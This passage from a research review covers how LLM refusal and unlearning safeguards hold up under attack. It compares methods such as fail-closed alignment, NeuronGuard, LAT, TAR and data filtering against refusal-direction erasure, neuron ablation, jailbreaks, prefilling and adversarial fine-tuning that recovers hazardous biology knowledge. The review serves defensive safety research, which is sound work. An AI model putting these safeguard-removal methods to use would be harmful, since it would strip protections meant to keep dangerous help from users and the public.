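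The results in Coalson and Hong's *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) conflict with those reported for ReFAT. When they recomputed the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, attacks that erased the trained model's refusal direction still succeeded 75.8% of the time. They say that directions computed this way were unstable. They left ReFAT itself out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. The figures for ReFAT therefore come mainly from its developers' own experiments.

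### Erasing every direction found so far

A model trained without one direction can come to rely on another. Coalson and Hong respond by finding the new direction, erasing it along with the old one, and training again. They call the goal fail-closed alignment, borrowing a term for safety systems that default to denying access when a part fails. One round has four steps:

1. Use gradients to search for a direction that causes refusal when added and stops refusal when erased.
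2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests with every direction on the list erased, at all layers and tokens.
4. In the same training, keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, with nothing erased.

They run ten rounds and keep the version that best resists jailbreaks on a separate set of 50 requests.

Erasing several directions takes some care, because they need not be at right angles. Take $r_1=(1,0)$, $r_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and an activation of $(2,1)$. Erasing $r_1$ leaves $(0,1)$. Erasing $r_2$ from that leaves $(-0.48,0.36)$, which has a component along $r_1$ again. Coalson and Hong avoid this by computing a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. With these vectors as the columns of $Q_k$, they replace each activation $h$ with

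$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

In the example, this leaves $(0,0)$.

The search accepts a new direction even if only a tiny part of it lies outside the span of the earlier ones. This makes the directions linearly independent, but only erasing them together can test whether the model can still refuse through one when it has lost the others.

### Several directions or independent directions

Coalson and Hong compared two versions of Llama-3-8B. In one, each round of training erased all the directions found so far. In the other, each round erased only the newest direction, so the model could use the older ones again.

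Both versions ended up with several directions that could cause refusal. The researchers gave the model harmless requests and added each of the ten directions separately. In each version, five of the ten directions made the model answer fewer than 80% of the requests. Three made it answer fewer than 10% in the version trained with joint erasure, and one did in the other version.

Erasing all ten directions together produced an attack success rate of 1% in the model trained with joint erasure and 97% in the model trained with one erasure at a time. The second model had several directions that could cause refusal, but no way to refuse without them. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a safeguard can survive.

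The 1% result is weaker evidence that the model can withstand unexpected damage, because the tenth round trains it to refuse under exactly this erasure. The result mainly shows that the training carries over to new requests.

It also doesn't show how the model still refuses. The first five directions were active when the model read harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity to the activations of 0.07 to 0.08, but the last five had similarities of about zero. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in a nonlinear way that no single direction captures.

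The five active directions look like redundancy, since the undamaged model already uses them. Whatever produces refusals after all ten directions are removed might also have been active all along, or it might be compensation that begins only in response to the damage.

Jailbreaks seem to have trouble suppressing all five active directions. GCG weakened each of them by only 10 to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts from known jailbreak templates, weakened the first two directions by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%.

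A separate experiment shows how much a model's refusals can depend on one direction. FlipAttack reverses the order of the words in a request and asks the model to restore the original order. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer, and it weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left the rate at 80%, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

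### How it compares with LAT

Fail-closed training and LAT protected models almost equally well against ordinary jailbreaks. Averaged over six attacks and five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 1.64% for fail-closed training and 2.08% for LAT. The adjusted $p$-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This calculation accounts for chance differences between prompts but not between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

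Neither method was better on every model. LAT had the lower average attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, partly because FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed Gemma and never against the LAT version. Fail-closed training did better against PAIR, which succeeded at most 4.0% of the time against any fail-closed model, compared with up to 17.5% against LAT models.

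The difference was clearer for harmless requests. Fail-closed models answered 88.5% of them on average and LAT models 77.6%. Llama-2-7B accounts for part of this gap, and without it the averages would be about 93% and 85%. On harmless requests that look suspicious, the original Llama-2-7B complied 72% of the time, the fail-closed version 46% and the LAT version 10%.

The two methods differed far more when Coalson and Hong erased a refusal direction from the finished models. They tried two directions, one computed as the usual difference in averages and one found by a new gradient search, and estimated both from the model under test. The table gives the two attack success rates as percentages separated by a slash.

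| Model | Original | LAT | Embedding-space training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 7.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 25.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
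| Average | 75.4 | 22.4 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 2.5 |

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether LAT can hide a weakness. The LAT versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to only 2.0% and 3.3% of jailbreaks on average, but erasing one direction raised these rates to more than half. Both models depended heavily on that direction, which could not be seen from their good scores on prompts.

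The results do not show that LAT always does this, since the LAT version of Gemma-2-9B lost almost nothing and that of Llama-2-7B lost little. Abbas and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit in Llama 2, but they used untargeted LAT and counted refusals rather than harmful answers. We don't know why the outcome varies so much between models. Still, LAT had the highest average of the four existing defences in the comparison. One of the others, refusal training on partly written harmful answers, uses no adversarial perturbation and averaged about 12%.

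The exact effect of erasing the usual refusal direction is uncertain. For Llama-3-8B after LAT, it gave an attack success rate of 45.0% in the ReFAT study, 91.0% in the DeepRefusal study and 51.5% here. The studies used different requests and judges, and the ReFAT study set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests rather than to zero. In all three, the rate was far above the 0 to 3.3% that the LAT model showed on plain requests.

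### Spreading refusal across neurons

A safeguard can also depend on a small number of neurons. An attack called NeuroStrike finds the neurons most responsible for refusal and switches them off. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of fail-closed training to this problem, and developers can use its method while fine-tuning a model for another task.

To find the important neurons, NeuronGuard trains a simple classifier at each layer to tell 750 harmful requests from 750 harmless ones. It marks the 5% of neurons that the classifier weights most heavily towards "harmful", and it repeats the process every 200 training steps because the important neurons change. The safety loss has three parts:

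$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}^{\text{abl}}+D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{abl}}\,\Vert\,P\big)$$

The first part rewards refusing harmful requests in normal operation, and the second rewards refusing them with the marked neurons set to zero. The third penalises differences between the model's token probabilities with those neurons off ($P_{\text{abl}}$) and on ($P$).

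Training for safety can conflict with training for the task. When the two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ point in opposing directions, meaning $g_1\cdot g_2<0$, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the part that works against the other:

$$\hat g_1=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three models to classify the sentiment of film reviews. NeuroStrike's success rate fell from 89% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 83% to 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 81% to 2% in Falcon3-7B. Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded at most 1% of the time. Classification accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

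They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using Llama:

| Version | NeuroStrike success | Accuracy on reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training only | 71% | 92% |
| No penalty for differing outputs | 78% | 89% |
| No correction of conflicting gradients | 80% | 59% |
| Same neurons switched off throughout | 29% | 92% |
| Full NeuronGuard | 4% | 92% |

Switching off the same neurons throughout was much less effective, which suggests that refusal moves to new neurons during training. Removing either the penalty for differing outputs or the gradient correction left the model slightly more vulnerable than plain refusal training did. The low success rate therefore depends on the whole combination, and the experiment does not show how much of it comes from spreading refusal over more neurons.

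The theoretical guarantee does not settle this either. It assumes that each of $s$ safety neurons gives an attacker an independent chance $\alpha$ of success, and that one success is enough. The attacker then succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^s$. If the defence puts a share $\rho$ of these neurons out of the attacker's reach, the probability falls to $1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$. With 20 neurons, a 5% chance for each and half out of reach, the probability falls from 64% to 40%.

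Redundancy makes a model safer because an attacker has to defeat every pathway. If each of $n$ independent pathways fails with probability $\beta$, they all fail with probability $\beta^n$. In the theorem, however, extra safety neurons make the model less safe. The theorem also treats the marked neurons as permanently off, but NeuronGuard switches them off only during training, so an attacker can still reach them in the released model.

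### Tests with directions and neurons not used in training

In all of these methods, the training procedure determines what is erased, but an attacker can search the finished model for something else to erase. As long as harmful and harmless requests produce different average activations, the attacker can compute a new direction from that difference. This direction may not control refusal, so researchers have to test whether erasing it disables refusal in each model.

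Coalson and Hong's own tests include such a case in the fail-closed Llama-3-8B. Erasing all ten directions that the model had trained without gave an attack success rate of 1%, but erasing one new direction, optimised for the finished model, gave 17%. In the other three models, erasing the new direction gave at most 1.5%.

The new direction also exposed a weakness in DeepRefusal. On Llama-3-8B, its developers tried five ways of choosing the direction and found success rates of at most 1.3%, while the gradient search in Coalson and Hong's comparison reached 37.5%. The stronger search may not explain the whole gap, because Coalson and Hong may have used a different version of the model and different test requests.

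Coalson and Hong erased each new direction separately. In a stronger test, the attacker would erase one direction, search again and erase both, as the training does. If the attack's success rate rose quickly over a few rounds, the training would have added only a few more directions for the attacker to find.

Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard against an attacker who knows how it works and who, for five rounds, finds the important neurons, switches them off and searches again. This attack succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 83% on the undefended model. An attack that searched with small neural networks, which can detect combinations of neurons that a simple classifier misses, succeeded 5% of the time. They explain that the attacker has to eliminate every source of refusal, while the defence works as long as enough of them remain.

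*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) addresses the same worry about a related method, which keeps the original refusal neurons off throughout retraining and randomly switches off others. It reports that new neurons in different layers took over after each round of removal, that attack success stayed low, and that the protection held against two other ways of choosing the 3,700 neurons to remove. The new neurons may have changed in response to the damage, or they may have contributed all along and become the most important ones left.

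Robustness in one part of the network can partly carry over to another. Coalson and Hong trained their models only against erased directions, but also tested them by switching off neurons that mattered for safety and not general ability. Three of the four original models reached attack success rates of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The fail-closed models typically lost about 19% before reaching that level, so an attacker could still break them this way but would end up with a less capable model.

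The protection did not carry over to every kind of attack. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B had refused almost perfectly with ten directions erased, but when Coalson and Hong wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer for it, it continued with harmful content 83.5 to 87.5% of the time. The fail-closed versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 resisted this prefilling much better, continuing with harmful content at most 5.5% of the time.

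DeepRefusal shows the same gap on Llama-3-8B. Prefilling attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against the model trained with the full method, and 83.7% of the time when Xie and colleagues left out the training on partly written answers. A model that learns to refuse without its refusal direction does not necessarily learn to stop once it has started to comply.

Developers can also make the refusal direction harder to find without adding any backup. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal and adjusts later components so that the model behaves as before. After an attacker removed the direction they could find, the defended Gemma-2-9B scored 14.7 points higher on refusal than the undefended model, but its rate of harmful outputs was about the same. The gain in refusal on Llama-3-8B was 2.16 points.

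A defence can also work well against jailbreaks while depending on one direction. *Activation consistency training*, the method in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), teaches a model a direction that makes it refuse jailbreaks. Subtracting that direction gradually restores the model's compliance.

Xie and colleagues call access to a model's hidden states an unrealistically strong assumption. That view is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, but Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't hold for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can also retrain it, a case Xie and colleagues leave out of scope.

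## Tests of tamper resistance against weight changes

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can change the layers that compensate for a disturbance, because those layers consist of weights.

The toy model from the theoretical analysis shows how this could happen without any intention to attack the compensation. With $s$ for the early signal (normally 3), $c$ for the later layer's fixed contribution (normally 1) and $k$ for the strength of its correction, the sum that has to exceed 2 for a refusal is

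$$R = s + c + k(3-s)$$

Plain gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the sum:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s}=1-k,\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial c}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial k}=3-s$$

With $k=0.7$, training against refusal lowers $c$ more than three times as fast as it lowers $s$. The correction does not prevent this, because it responds only to a weak early signal and not to a change in its own layer. Once $s$ has dropped a little, training starts to lower $k$ too. A safeguard that depends on compensation could therefore withstand large perturbations and still fail after brief fine-tuning.

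### Tampering with unlearned models

Che and colleagues compared attacks on activations and on weights across 65 models. To make 64 of them, they used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B and saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training. The other was a published model. They tested each model against five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which perturbed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned the model.

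The table shows accuracy on the biology test for the best version from each of five of the methods. Guessing would score 25%. Conversation quality is scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
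| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, and ELM trains the model to write like someone unfamiliar with the subject. Circuit breaking pushes activations on hazardous text until they are at right angles to the original ones. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, looks by far the most resistant, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

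LAT did not help here. Tampering restored about 84% of the lost accuracy in the model trained with RMU and LAT, and about 70% in the model trained with RMU alone. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, had found that LAT slowed relearning. The two studies used different models and attacks, and the LAT model in this comparison had unlearned less before tampering. LAT may therefore still help in some cases, but evidently not reliably.

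Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks predict how well a model resists prompt attacks. Across the 65 models, the success of prompt attacks correlated with the success of activation attacks, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it gave a cautious estimate of the worst case.

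The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, which most of the researchers had not seen. The correlations weakened, and the clearest remaining ones were for deleting weights and for harmless fine-tuning. On 60 of the 65 models, fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the new attack. Activation attacks are therefore a useful but limited substitute for unknown prompts. The models are also far from independent, since nearly all are successive versions from eight training runs.

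The results for refusal are less clear. Che and colleagues tested nine published versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of them meant to refuse harmful requests, including models trained with LAT and circuit breaking. Tampering broke the refusals of all eight. With so few models, the researchers found no reliable relation between the success of tampering and the success of ordinary prompt attacks, although the success of tampering was correlated with that of one commercial multi-turn attack.

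Another result suggests that weight changes affect models in ways that activation attacks do not. In the researchers' analysis of the unlearning results, the strongest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology papers from every other attack, including the activation attacks. This could be because fine-tuning disabled layers that otherwise compensate, or simply because it taught the model some biology.

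### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Relearning cannot explain all the recovery. A single training step on biology text that the benchmark's makers classify as non-hazardous raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on such text could hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

The knowledge could have survived in two ways. Unlearning may have blocked only the output of the original mechanism, in which case a small weight change removes the block. Or it may have disabled the main mechanism but left a backup with the same facts, which fine-tuning then brings into use.

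The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who checks unlearning one component at a time. Suppose two MLP layers can supply a fact, but the second is inactive while the first is working. An editor removes the fact from the first layer, inspects that layer and finds the fact gone. The second layer then takes over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Testing the second layer beforehand might not have helped, since such tests can miss an inactive backup.

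Unlearning that trains on the model's answers has to suppress the backup as well, or the answers would not change. But it can do this without deleting the information stored in the backup.

Che and colleagues leave the mechanisms behind weak and robust removal to future work, and their results fit both explanations. Researchers could test the explanations by recording which components supply an answer in the original model and after recovery. If the components are the same, fine-tuning has probably removed a block, but a backup is more likely if others have taken over. A model that never learned the facts should go through the same fine-tuning as a control, since new learning could also change which components matter.

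### Training against simulated fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR (tamper attack resistance), which does with weights what LAT does with activations. It first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard would survive it. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights $\theta$ after a simulated attack, the objective is roughly

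$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

where the second term preserves the model's other abilities and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In principle, this should discourage any compensation that a few steps of training can undo. TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, after tests with 28 attacks.

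The claim did not hold when the attacks were repeated with different random seeds. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the published model, using the developers' code. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

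The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so the developers had not misreported anything. But an attacker can try more than once, and if an attack works in only 40% of runs, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%.

The same thing happened with RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful questions towards noise. Its original tests always presented the training data in the same order, which removed any randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, in two of the original conditions the most successful of five attack runs made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. Switching to a widely used training library made the attacks on both defences more consistent.

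Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR had resisted some attacks. Fine-tuning the defended model began with extremely large gradients, which they suspect damaged the weights before the model could recover any knowledge. When they stabilized the start of training, the attack worked reliably. As with gradient masking, the earlier attacks had failed even though a successful attack existed.

Even before an attack, the score depended on the question format. The first published TAR model answered about 25% of the biology questions correctly in the standard format and more than 45% when the same questions were presented as a chat. TAR's developers released a second version after finding biology text in data that was supposed to preserve the model's other abilities. This version no longer had the weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology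 is. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 5%, compared with 74% for the original model. It also gave harmful answers to 19% of the requests in one refusal test, up from 4%.

### Searching for the strongest attack

These findings suggest that a fixed list of attacks is a poor test of a defence. Hossain and colleagues instead tuned nine attacks separately for each of 21 models, with 40 trials per attack-model pair. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies but is too damaged to be very useful. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

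At least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models, which included published versions of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT, circuit breaking, TAR and ReFAT. ReFAT teaches a model to refuse without the refusal direction, but this did not protect the model once attackers could change its weights.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced the harm caused by fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average for malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

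Fine-tuning on harmful data produced average scores of 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the attack. The one attack that perturbed activations rather than weights had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Later layers may have damped the perturbation, or the attack may be weaker. Hossain and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

Some defences work against a weak enough attack. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened form of fine-tuning, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harm scores were at least 0.82 on all three models for both defences tuned this way. The larger models they tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

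Counting training steps can make a defence look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out in their review of open-weight risks that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

A single measurement at the end of fine-tuning also doesn't show how a safeguard fails. *TamperTest* describes a benchmark that measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score. This would distinguish a model that stops refusing immediately from one that keeps refusing for most of the run.

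Changing the type of attack can matter as much as making it longer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) criticises defences against fine-tuning on these grounds. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer open models and found that resistance to refusal removal varied by release, method and budget. The study did not measure self-repair.

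### Where fine-tuning does its damage

Lee and colleagues came closer to showing what happens inside models by freezing layers in six of them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples cut its refusal rate from 92–96% to at most 1%, even with the first 18 of its 32 layers frozen.

The frozen layers still processed each request exactly as before, so any refusal signal they produced must have been intact, but the layers above them no longer acted on it. The depth at which the original model's activations could restore refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

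The reverse experiment tests something closer to compensation. When the researchers let only the first four layers change, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models. The later layers kept their original weights and could in principle have made up for the damage, but they did not do so well enough to keep the models refusing. They may still have repaired some of it. Fine-tuning favours changes that affect the answer, so it would tend to produce damage that the later layers repair badly.

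When only the last layer or two could change, four of the models still ended with refusal rates of 13% or less, but the two OLMo-2 models kept between 33% and 96% of their refusals. Lee and colleagues do not explain why.

Refusal rates also exaggerate the harm in some of these tests. Freezing the early layers of OLMo-2-13B left almost no explicit refusals after the attack, yet the share of answers that an automated judge rated unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Across the six models, many more answers neither refused nor gave harmful help. Most of these contained a legal or ethical warning, so some cautious behaviour evidently survived without explicit refusals.

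Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its refusals after training on five or ten harmful examples, but lost them after training on 25. Freezing could protect a company whose customer accidentally includes a few harmful examples in a dataset, but it would not stop someone who can choose how many to include.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a method that repairs a model after an attack. Fine-tuning often changes the weights mostly along a few directions, so they removed the two strongest directions of the change. This brought refusal back to 76–100% on four models wherever the attack had worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired model recovered 99% of its original refusal rate after a short attack and 35% after a longer one. When the attacker planned for the repair during training, the model recovered none of its original refusal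 rate. A detector meant to warn of failed repairs caught 3 of 14.

### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents that mentioned terms related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and the resulting model did about as well on tests of general ability as the one trained on unfiltered data.

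The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that this was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They ran the attack twice with each of two fine-tuning methods.

In their comparison, circuit breaking, with or without LAT, suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering did before any tampering. Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text then quickly undid this suppression, but the same training did not improve the filtered models' scores. This is what we would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that remains in the weights and filtered models have little to recover.

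Shortcuts can raise scores on the biology test, which affects many of these studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so they used subsets designed to prevent such shortcuts. Some of the recovery in Che and colleagues' experiments could be due to shortcuts, although choosing the longest answer can't by itself explain scores of 66% or 71%. Activation attacks worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the questions were multiple choice, but not when the model had to assess each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks worked through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

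The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this and resisted activation attacks better than either method alone. None of the defenses tested withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage.

Filtering training data alone does not protect refusal either. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on different kinds of safety data. They removed a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations and left its weights unchanged. The version trained only on filtered data lost many of its refusals. The most resistant version combined filtering with cautionary rewrites of unsafe text, labels for harmful content and examples of refusals. The study used only 50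 harmful prompts per model, so small differences between versions mean little.

### A challenge to the filtering result

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether slow recovery shows that the knowledge is missing, because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds.

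A small example shows why. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $f=uv$. For a small step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes the output by about

$$\Delta f\approx-\eta\,(u^2+v^2)\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{df}$$

If $u=v=1$, the output is 1 and the factor in brackets is 2. If $u=10$ and $v=0.1$, the output is still 1, but the factor is about 100. The second version learns about fifty times faster at first, even though both start with the same output.

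Rosati and colleagues turn this into a limit on guarantees. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the number of updates an attack needs, and let $T_g(\theta)$ be any rewriting of the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. If a guarantee $B$ depends only on how much information the model contains, it has to hold for every such rewriting, including the one that recovers fastest:

$$B\le\inf_g\,\tau\big(T_g(\theta)\big)$$

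They also construct a model whose representation contains no information about the right answers but which still recovers in one step. The absence of this information at release therefore does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

They then rewrote the attention weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing what the models compute, and fine-tuned them on biology questions. These are the average accuracies over three seeds:

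| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights are written. Their evidence for this is weaker than that for their theorem. On new questions, which test knowledge better, the faster-learning filtered model was still 6 points behind the ordinary unfiltered one. A fairer comparison would also let the unfiltered model learn as fast as possible. Their runs lasted 293 updates, compared with up to 10,000 steps in the original study.

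Their results undermine the use of step counts to measure missing knowledge, because the unfiltered model came to look as resistant as the filtered one while retaining all its knowledge.

### Which claims hold up

No safeguard in these studies survives every change of attack, budget and seed while leaving the model useful. The evidence is strongest for filtering, whose advantage held across repeated long runs and under harmless fine-tuning. But the size of that advantage is now disputed, and the advantage disappears when the attacker supplies the missing information. There is narrower evidence that freezing layers and tuned defences such as Booster can limit the damage from small amounts of harmful data on some models. TAR's broader claim failed when only the seed changed. LAT slowed relearning in one study, but the evidence does not show that it resists weight changes in general.

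The implications for compensation are less clear, because these tests score the model's answers or, in Lee and colleagues' case, find where refusal can be restored. They do not measure how strongly the later layers correct a disturbance or whether fine-tuning weakens that correction.

A researcher could measure this by applying the same small perturbation to an early layer at several points during fine-tuning, each time recording how much of it the later layers cancel and how strong the refusal signal is without the perturbation. If the cancellation weakened well before the refusal signal did, that would suggest fine-tuning had disabled the compensation first. If the signal faded while the cancellation stayed the same, the safeguard would have failed for another reason.

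Resistance to fine-tuning cannot replace a measurement of compensation between layers. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the attention weights, every layer still computed the same output from the same input. Any compensation between layers was therefore unchanged, but the models' apparent tamper resistance changed.
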